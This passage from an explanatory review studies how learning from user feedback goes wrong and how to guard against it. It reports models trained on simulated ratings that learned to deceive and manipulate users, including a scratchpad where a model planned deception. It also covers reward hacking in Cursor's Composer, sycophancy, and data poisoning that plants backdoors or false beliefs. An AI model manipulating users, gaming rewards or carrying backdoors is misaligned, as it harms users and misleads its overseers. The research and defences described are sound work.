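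The researchers trained the model in four settings using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so needs no side-by-side comparisons. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again, until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | Why ratings could mislead | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
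| Booking a trip or a table | The user cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who go ahead have a good experience at first | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had seldom behaved this way outside the advice setting, apart from some agreement with users' politics. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model could learn to manipulate users without planning far ahead. It also did not have to change what users wanted. A user who wrongly believes a flight has been booked still wants the same thing as before, but gives a rating based on false information.

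### How two per cent of users can be enough

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

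A made-up example shows why such a small share of users can matter. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 5 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.8, so training would soon eliminate this behavior. Encouraging only the gameable users changes the average by 0.02 × 5 = +0.1. The gain is small, but nothing offsets it, because the other 98% get the same answers as before.

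This works only if the model can tell users apart. Let s be the share of gameable users, t the probability that the model encourages one of them, and f the probability that it encourages anyone else. With equal gains and losses, targeting raises the average rating when

s × t > (1 − s) × f

At s = 2%, the model must be more than 49 times as likely to encourage a gameable user as anyone else. This was easy in the main experiment, because each conversation came with a user profile, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It was also easy when the only clue was whether the profile suggested that the user liked red or blue.

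The model was worse at targeting gameable users when both groups began with identical messages and it had to infer the difference from the rest of the conversation. When half the users were gameable, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of the others. Those rates satisfy the inequality when 50% of users are gameable but fall far short of it at 2%, so a small share of gameable users is most dangerous when the system has good information about each person, as chatbots that remember past conversations often do.

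### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. Those tests were poor at detecting the harm anyway, since scores often barely changed when all users were gameable and were no different from the original model's when only 2% were.

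The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this steering, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

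The filter also failed because it left in borderline conversations. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful ones, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from those that remained, because the more indulgent answers among them earned better ratings.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem. When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, its notes nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though some also included plans to deceive the user for that supposed benefit.

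### How far the result extends

Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and again found a marked rise in harmful behaviour. The main weakness is that no real person took part. A booking tool that always fails is also unusual, and the experiment shows what can emerge but not how often it would. The researchers considered a version with real users too costly and ethically doubtful. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

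Later work suggests that gameable users may not be a fixed minority. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance varied with the wording of a message, even when the tasks were comparable. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which persisted a week later. If susceptibility depends on the situation, many more than 2% of users might be gameable at one time or another, but a system would need to recognise when a user is susceptible as well as which users are.

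### Avoiding a bad rating

The booking model that talked users out of travelling was influencing them, but it was also avoiding a task on which it would have received a bad rating. Avoidance can also occur without any persuasion, as Cursor found when it trained its coding tools on live use. (The product became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

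Some avoidance is deliberate. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained Tab, which suggests code as a developer types. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the developer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

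The model should therefore make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Given the same number of opportunities, developers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can take a wider range of actions, including editing files and running commands. In each training cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, runs its own tests on the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Feedback on an older version may not apply to the current one.

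Jackson and colleagues report three gains for Composer 1.5 in live comparisons. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

The training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen even if training never rewarded those calls. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure −1. An attempt with a valid call and a 20% chance of success then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. A discarded example has no effect on the model, so invalid calls become relatively more common. Cursor fixed this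 by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

The other hack was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Developers often want such questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise how often Composer made edits. In terms of the Tab formula, one way to do this is to give a small penalty, c, for not acting. The model should then act whenever p is above 0.25 − c, so a penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 25% to 15%.

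Han and colleagues saw the opposite at Meta, where the chatbots trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The type of feedback a system learns from can affect whether it asks too many questions or too few.

Avoiding risky requests can also make a quality measure look better. Suppose a coding agent receives 100 easy requests, on which 90% of its edits last, and 100 risky ones, on which 50% last. If it attempts them all, 140 of 200 edits last, or 70%. If it answers every risky request with a question, 90 of 100 edits last, or 90%, but users get 50 fewer lasting edits. There is no evidence that Composer's reported gain arose this way, but a company that tracks the share of edits that last also needs to track how many edits the system makes.

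### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between a user's reaction and the reward may have a loophole. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating than it would be on a benchmark, where cheating just raises the score. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because users trying to get work done will object to it.

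Models can cheat on simulated tasks. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used to train Composer 2.5. In one case, the model recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache instead of working it out. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and will then try tricks to raise its reward.

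However, neither of Composer's live hacks fits the argument very well. A single clarifying question usually looks reasonable, so individual users had little reason to complain, and only monitoring the overall editing rate exposed the problem. Users may well have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which it did not in either case.

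The argument is strongest where users can quickly check the result. A developer can run the code, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security flaw discovered months later doesn't affect that feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between reports, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished piece of work. Whether the feedback is clearer depends on whether users can still inspect what the agent did.

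When users cannot judge a result, their reactions are weaker evidence of its quality. Han and colleagues found that training on love reactions increased them most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where nothing like a failed test exposes a bad answer. Recommenders have a similar problem. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also argues that real user signals reduce reward hacking, and reports that training on them raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But those signals took viewing duration into account, so longer viewing is weak evidence that users were better off.

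The argument is weakest where the system has changed the user who gives the rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, most often because Claude validated a belief or told the user what to do. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements and showed signs of harm, often including regret. Users who have adopted a false belief may rate the conversation highly because they haven't noticed the harm.

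These are correlations. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The study also found that using a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not change the rate of such answers much. Raw user ratings may therefore be a riskier training target than a reward model that also draws on other judgements, though this one did not reliably discourage the behaviour.

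## Wrong corrections in a conversation or in stored memory

Most of the failures described so far involve training. A language model can also go wrong without any change to its weights, because everything a user has said in a conversation can shape the next answer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many moons Mars has. The chatbot correctly answers two, and the user replies, "No, it has three." The model processes the whole conversation before it answers again, so this objection may change its answer to three. The new answer then becomes part of the conversation too. If the user then asks for a quiz about the planets, the model will write it from a conversation that contains two statements that Mars has three moons and only one that it has two.

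If the chatbot has a memory, the error can outlast the conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software extracts notes from past conversations and stores them. For each new request, the software retrieves the notes that seem related and adds them to the prompt. A note such as "Mars has three moons" could therefore change an answer months later, even if the user hasn't disputed anything in the new conversation.

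### How far an objection should move an answer

An objection is evidence, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change. Let

L = probability that the user objects to a wrong answer / probability that the user objects to a right one

An objection divides the odds that the answer is right by L. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and its user objects to 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so L is 2. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The model should be a little less sure but keep its answer. One objection would make the answer more likely wrong than right only if L were above 9. If the user objects to everything, L is 1 and her objections carry no information.

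A less confident model should react differently to the same objection. If it starts out 60% confident, the odds that its answer is right fall from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, or 43%. Even then, the user's own suggestion is not necessarily the most likely answer. Silence is also weak evidence. This user lets 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones pass, so if she does not object, the model's confidence should rise from 90% to 92%.

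Objections from four such users, each judging independently, would lower the 90% to 36%. A chatbot with a memory can reach the same figure from one user's objection if it saves the objection and treats the note as new evidence in three later conversations. This is another case of the double counting that Daee and colleagues corrected.

In practice, nobody knows L exactly. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) use Bayes' rule to judge whether a change was warranted, not to describe how models work. They also argue for judging a change by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

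One study tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer. It added a sentence to each question supporting a wrong option and attributed the sentence to different sources. The models reasonably followed experts and textbooks more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. But they also chose the wrong option when a user offered no support for it, and did so more often than when a third party offered no support.

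Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, rather than the user, made little difference. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be a general tendency to rely on claims in the prompt, although training that rewards agreement could still contribute. If so, a false note in memory can lead to wrong answers even when no user will see them.

### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers repaired

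A test of how models respond to pushback should measure both how many right answers they abandon and how many wrong ones they correct. Counting only abandoned right answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer, even when it is wrong. An early test, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, asked models "Are you sure?" *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reversed about 46% of their answers and that accuracy fell by 17% on average.

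*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions. A scripted challenger rebutted each answer at four levels of strength. The weakest rebuttal was a plain contradiction, and the next three successively added a claim of expertise, a justification and a made-up citation. Answers went from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. *SycEval* adds the two figures and reports 58% sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this label covers both yielding to mere pressure and accepting a valid challenge.

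The 14.7% is also a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. The first answer must have been wrong in at least 43.5% of cases, so it was right in at most 56.5%. The models therefore abandoned a right answer in at least 26% (14.7/56.5) of the cases where they had one.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both rates separately. Under identical pushback, a small Qwen model replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and repaired 12.5% of its wrong answers. A small Llama model had rates of 43.1% and 14.0%. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of right answers lost and r the share of wrong answers repaired, then

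accuracy after pushback = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

If the Qwen model started with 70% of its answers right and a user challenged all of them, its accuracy would fall to 44.5%. Real users are more likely to challenge wrong answers, but at these rates they would have to challenge a wrong answer about eight times as often as a right one to improve accuracy.

Bare pushback contains little information, so a low repair rate is partly expected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared pressure with evidence. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When the model was wrong, it received a reference note supporting the right answer, presented either as a neutral document or as the user's opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

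| Model | Right answers lost to pressure | Wrong answers repaired by a reference note | Wrong answers repaired when the user stated the same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B shows that a model can resist pressure and still use evidence. The two Llama models accepted unsupported suggestions more often than well-supported ones.

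Some recent models seldom drop a claim when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues challenged the answers of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. The share dropped ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. These figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones, so GPT-5.2 may have dropped few claims because most were right, or because it seldom drops a claim even when it is wrong. A third of all replies contained an apology, but most of those kept the original claim, so an apology does not reliably indicate that the model has changed its answer.

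Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar ambiguity in newer models. In one comparison, the user's suggested answer was right for half the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from the source described as trustworthy. Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants in *SycoBench-600* and likewise found that willingness to change an answer does not imply an ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

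*Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports more encouraging results from ten models that answer questions about images. Three invented peers contradicted each model's first answer, and gave the right answer whenever the model had been wrong. After adjustment, all ten models corrected a statistically significant number of wrong answers, and for five of them the rate of abandoning right answers was indistinguishable from zero. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they would give in. In one example, two models both reported 99% confidence before and after the peers' answers, but one kept its answer while the other gave in and described three holes that were not in the picture.

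A user can also do harm by agreeing with a wrong answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), researchers planted wrong answers for models to continue from. With no feedback from the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 11% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 41%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, both rates fell to about zero.

All these rates depend on wording. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models appeared to abandon 0.9% of their answers under one phrasing of the pushback and 25–30% under others meant to be equivalent. In many of these cases the model hadn't abandoned its answer, but had, for example, replied that it had no friends when told that its friends disagreed.

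### Long histories and user profiles

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) report that a history of interaction often makes models more sycophantic. They distinguish agreement sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, from perspective sycophancy, in which a model's answers mirror the user's outlook.

Xiang and colleagues examined the effect of history saved as notes. In a preliminary test, they preceded each factual question with a false but natural-sounding memory, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

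They then tested seven memory systems on simulated conversations. Some of the factual questions concerned subjects the user had mentioned before, but the user's earlier remarks should not have affected the answers. For example, a user's fondness for a city should not change which city the model names as a capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly without memory and 56–63% with the memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to 26–36%. Better retrieval would not solve most of this problem, because in the three systems examined most closely, over 60% of all errors with Qwen3-8B occurred after the software had found the relevant notes.

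### Agents that store lessons from feedback

The same mechanism can improve a system when the feedback is right. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a memory to an agent that handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, four times each. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and it succeeded only if it left the customer database in exactly the right state.

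After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for similar cases, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, it learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In another version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

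| Model | No memory | One-bit verdict | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Without a memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of these at least once with verdicts and 22 with full corrections. However, after succeeding at a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts, compared with 65% with full corrections.

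The feedback in this experiment was perfectly reliable, because it came from the program that scored the tasks. Tablan and colleagues say that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they did not study that problem. In their design, a wrong correction could do more damage than a wrong verdict, because it would give the agent a bad approach to follow, whereas a false report of failure would make it avoid a good one. The agent stores corrections under the heading "VERIFIED RULE", and its instructions forbid it to weaken these rules or, with one narrow exception, to merge them with others. Each model also improved when it read the other's notes, so it could presumably pick up the other's mistakes.

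Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, store corrections as numbers. Their system chooses from a short list, and the user either accepts the choice or revokes it and names a replacement. The underlying model stays fixed. For each user, the system keeps a count of past choices and two sets of adjustments to the model's scores, which together take up at most 324 bytes. After a revocation, the preferred option should beat the rejected one by a margin of 1. If it falls short, the system adjusts its scores by

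step = the smaller of 1 and shortfall / d²

multiplied by the difference between the two options' internal descriptions, where d is the size of that difference. This raises the preferred option's lead by step × d². Suppose the preferred option trails by 0.5, so the shortfall is 1.5. If d² is 2, the step is 0.75 and the lead becomes exactly 1. If d² is 1, the cap limits the step to 1 and the lead becomes 0.5. The cap makes each correction's effect smaller in some cases, but a single mistaken revocation can still reverse the order of two options.

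Feng and colleagues tested the system on 92 people's choices among 15 tags for films. It correctly predicted 44.8% of the choices, compared with 39.4% for the fixed model alone. For choices made after at least two pieces of feedback, the system predicted 56.1% and the fixed model 41.6%. Stored feedback clearly helped, but the elaborate design may not have been necessary. A simple count that favoured recent choices reached 43.9%, and the difference between that and the system's 44.8% could be due to chance.

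They also ran a small test with eight simulated users and made 20% of the feedback wrong. The system scored 27.5%, slightly below the fixed model's 28.9%. But it trailed by a similar amount in a simulation with stable preferences and no added errors (24.0% against 25.6%), so the test does not show how much harm the wrong feedback did.

### Defences

Training a model to resist wrong corrections can also make it resist valid ones. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers under pressure, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected 53.7 points fewer of its wrong answers when given evidence. This trade-off did not appear on another set of questions, where the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Training the model both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones improved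 both behaviours on three of the four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found further evidence that giving in to users is linked to accepting valid corrections. In each of two small models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving in. The models then gave in less but also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources.

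Asking the user for reasons is more promising, because the answer can then change in response to evidence but not to insistence alone. But a user can repeat a false reason or make one up, as the challenger in SycEval did with citations. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments, a user's mere claim that a lookup tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as a result from the tool itself. A system should therefore consult the source instead of relying on the user's account of it.

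A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer can make a model fail even when it has reliable evidence for the right one. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for the right answer, but an insisting user still reduced accuracy by 32.9 percentage points for a Nemotron model and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss answered correctly without the user's claim, it failed 67 with it. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of these cases and declined to answer in 34, so a test that counted only agreement with the user would have missed most of the failures.

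Stronger models seem better at resolving conflicts between stored memories and evidence. A-Mem, one of the memory systems Xiang and colleagues tested, always gave Qwen3-8B both the evidence and the misleading memory, but the model answered correctly only 26% of the time. With the same system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 83% of the time.

General warnings in the prompt have mixed effects. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it handled conflicts with evidence much better if it could read the full conversation history. But it became 13–21% worse at using valid preferences. Asking it "Are you sure?" lowered its average performance by 10–28%, depending on the memory system, apparently because the question strengthened the notes' influence.

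A more specific remedy is to record who gave a correction, when, and on what grounds. For example, the system could store "On 3 March the user said, without a source, that Mars has three moons" instead of "Mars has three moons". It can then count the correction once, weigh it by the user's reliability, and delete it if it proves wrong. Models respond to descriptions of a source's reliability, so such labels may well help, though a false note labelled "verified" could do more harm than an unlabelled one. The Jev-DLC system keeps separate records for each user, which confines a mistake to one person. But it does not keep the individual corrections, so it cannot remove a bad one without resetting everything it has learned about that user.

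Dates also allow old notes to expire. Mem0, another system in Xiang and colleagues' tests, sometimes retrieved only a user's updated preference and sometimes the outdated one as well. Qwen3-8B was right in 53% of cases when it received only the updated preference and in 26% when it received both. The cases differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that old notes should not simply be left beside their replacements.

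Notes can also fade gradually. The recency-weighted count that Feng and colleagues tested multiplies the weight of past choices by 0.97 at each step, which halves it after about 23 steps. Accuracy was almost the same with fading (43.9%) as without it (43.7%), but the average user made only about eight choices, so there were few old choices to discount. Expiry suits preferences, which change, better than facts, because a false note misleads the system until it expires and a true one is lost just as quickly.

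## Caps on how far one user can move a shared system

A vote that helps train a shared model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a false note in one user's saved memory misleads only that user. Experiments on language models suggest that having many users may not be enough protection, even when each one contributes only a tiny share of the votes.

### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hostile user with no special access, who could only choose prompts and vote on the model's answers. The researchers mixed this user's votes with ordinary feedback from a public collection and used them to train open models with about 7 billion parameters. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main experiments, the hostile user supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

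One target was the claim that an invented animal exists. Before training, Zephyr chose this claim over the truth in 5% of two-option questions. After training, the rate was 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. To estimate an upper bound, the researchers also gave the attacker direct access to the training data, which no ordinary user has, and the rate rose to 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the damage.

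The attack also worked on false financial news, raising the rate from 34% to 80.7%. After an attack that favoured insecure code, the model wrote such code in 60% of its answers to open coding requests.

False facts were much harder to implant when the questions offered no answers to choose from. The model went back to what it had known before, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing careless code, is easier than overriding its knowledge.

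These results come from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the method Williams and colleagues used with simulated users. A method that learns from pairs of answers produced much smaller effects, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

### Why a crowd may not dilute the votes

No single user of a popular product would supply a tenth of its feedback, so the more relevant tests are those where ordinary votes greatly outnumber hostile ones. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share.

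The reason may be that most users vote on other things, so their honest votes don't outweigh the false ones as they would in a poll on a single question. Suppose that each example moves the model a small step towards the answer its user preferred, and that training goes through the data once. Two hundred votes for the same false claim then move the model 200 steps in the same direction. Another million votes on recipes and cover letters would do little to reverse those steps, because they move the model in unrelated directions. Hillel and colleagues offer much the same explanation as a hypothesis.

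Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a larger scale, with an attacker who writes training documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the models respond with gibberish, but only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

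They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot so that a trigger phrase made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The added examples were harmless requests, so this is evidence that unrelated data does not dilute an attack. They did not test how well contrary votes on the same question would dilute one.

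Neither study shows that one user could do this to a commercial chatbot. The models are small by current standards. Hillel and colleagues assembled the feedback themselves, so no company filtered it and no other users voted against the false claim. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments had the advantage of writing the training text. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether any would survive a real product's safety training. But the results undermine the assumption that a user who gives a tiny share of the feedback must have a tiny effect. To ensure that the effect is tiny, a developer has to enforce an influence bound, a guaranteed maximum on how far one user's feedback can change what the system learns.

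### From the mean to the regularised median

Limits on one user's influence are easiest to understand when users score something directly, such as a video, and the system publishes a single number. Suppose nine users give a video 0 and one gives it 100, so the mean is 10. If the last user enters 1,000 instead, the mean becomes 100. Without a limit on scores, one person can move the mean anywhere. Restricting scores to a fixed range helps when many people vote, but if a video has only one voter, that person still determines its score.

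The median, or middle score, is 0 in both cases. It is a standard remedy for extreme scores, but it also fails when there is only one voter, because that person's score is the median. It can jump when opinion is divided. If six users give a score of 0 and five give 100, the median is 0, but if one of the six switches to 100, the median becomes 100.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that large platforms cannot avoid these cases. Most items receive scores from only a small fraction of users, and some receive no scores from honest users. The chatbot's invented animal was one of these, since only the attacker had voted on it.

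Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for a property called Lipschitz resilience. Whatever the scores are, and whichever user the system leaves out,

|result with the user − result without the user| ≤ L

The designer chooses a fixed number L, which is the most that any one user can move the result. F hostile users together can therefore move it by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L.

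The regularised median does. If user n gives the score xₙ and has weight wₙ, the result is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ wₙ|z − xₙ|

The second term alone would give the ordinary weighted median. The first pulls the result towards 0, which serves as the default for an item that nobody has scored. The minimum lies where the slopes of the two terms cancel. The first term has slope z/L, and each user adds wₙ if z is above her score or −wₙ if it is below. Unless the result coincides with somebody's score, therefore,

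z = L × (total weight of users who scored above z − total weight of users who scored below z)

The result behaves as if a spring held it at 0 while each user pulled on it with a fixed force. A user who enters 1,000 pulls in the same direction and with the same force as one who enters 100.

The bound follows from the same picture. Suppose the result is z before a new user with weight w arrives. The old slope is zero at z and rises by at least 1/L per unit above z, so it is at least w at z + L × w. The new user can lower the slope there by at most w, which leaves the total at zero or above, so the new minimum is no higher than z + L × w. The same argument applies in the other direction, so one user moves the result by at most L × w.

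The table compares the three rules for L = 10 and equal weights of 1.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine users say 0, one says 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine users say 0, one says 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Six users say 0, five say 100 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Five users say 0, six say 100 | 55 | 100 | 10 |
| One user says 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Three users say 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
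| Ten users say 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The row with three users shows the cap's drawback. All three agree, and may well be right, but the system gives the video only 30. With a larger L, the system would respond faster to both honest and hostile users. As L grows without limit, the rule becomes the ordinary median.

Designers who prefer the mean can also cap each user's influence on it. Allouah and colleagues limit each score to a band around the regularised median and widen the band as more people vote. Once every score fits inside the band, the result is exactly the mean. With L = 10 and scores between −100 and 100, 80 voters are enough to guarantee this.

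### Tournesol's rule of three

Tournesol is an open-source website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that turns these comparisons into scores. The software estimates each user's score for each video, puts all users' scores on a common scale, and combines them with a variant of the regularised median. This variant leans towards the lower scores, so a video everyone thinks is good ranks above one that half the community loves and the other half hates.

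Tournesol sets L to 0.1, and no user's weight can exceed 1. One user can therefore move the combined score, x, by at most 0.1. The website displays

displayed score = 100x / √(1 + x²)

which always lies between −100 and 100. A video starts at 0, and Tournesol recommends it only if its displayed score reaches 20. One user can bring x to 0.1, for a displayed score of 10.0. Two can bring it to 0.2, for a score of 19.6, and three can bring it to 0.3, for 28.7. A video therefore needs at least three supporters, however enthusiastic the first two are.

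Jakylla (2023), a member of a Tournesol discussion forum, reported in August 2023 that this rule had just taken effect. Hoang and colleagues give the same threshold and the same L in September 2024, and add that Tournesol may change L as the platform gains importance. They had considered L = 0.05, at which a video would need five supporters, but feared that only videos with a very large number of raters would get a noteworthy score. They had also considered L = 0.2, at which two supporters would be enough and three could push a video above 40.

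A system has to put users on a common scale because people use numbers differently. One user might give two videos −2 and 0, while another gives the same videos 0 and 4. They may agree completely, with the second user starting from a higher point and spreading scores twice as widely. But if the system rescales everybody using a few users as the reference, those few gain influence over other people's scores. Allouah and colleagues warn that such methods usually break the cap, because the result can jump when the set of reference users or videos changes. Tournesol calibrates its scale on up to 100 of its most active users with enough trust, and uses capped rules for this step too. A user's indirect influence through the scale is added to the 0.1, but it cannot lift a video with only two raters above 19.6.

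However, the cap applies to accounts, and one person can run many false ones, known as sybils. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years as a sign of the scale of the problem. To counter it, Tournesol gives full trust, a value of 1, to users who verify an email address at an organisation where nobody can easily obtain several, such as the World Health Organization but not a free email provider. Other users can gain trust when trusted users vouch for them.

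Accounts without trust still have a say, but the software limits the extra weight that they can have on any one video:

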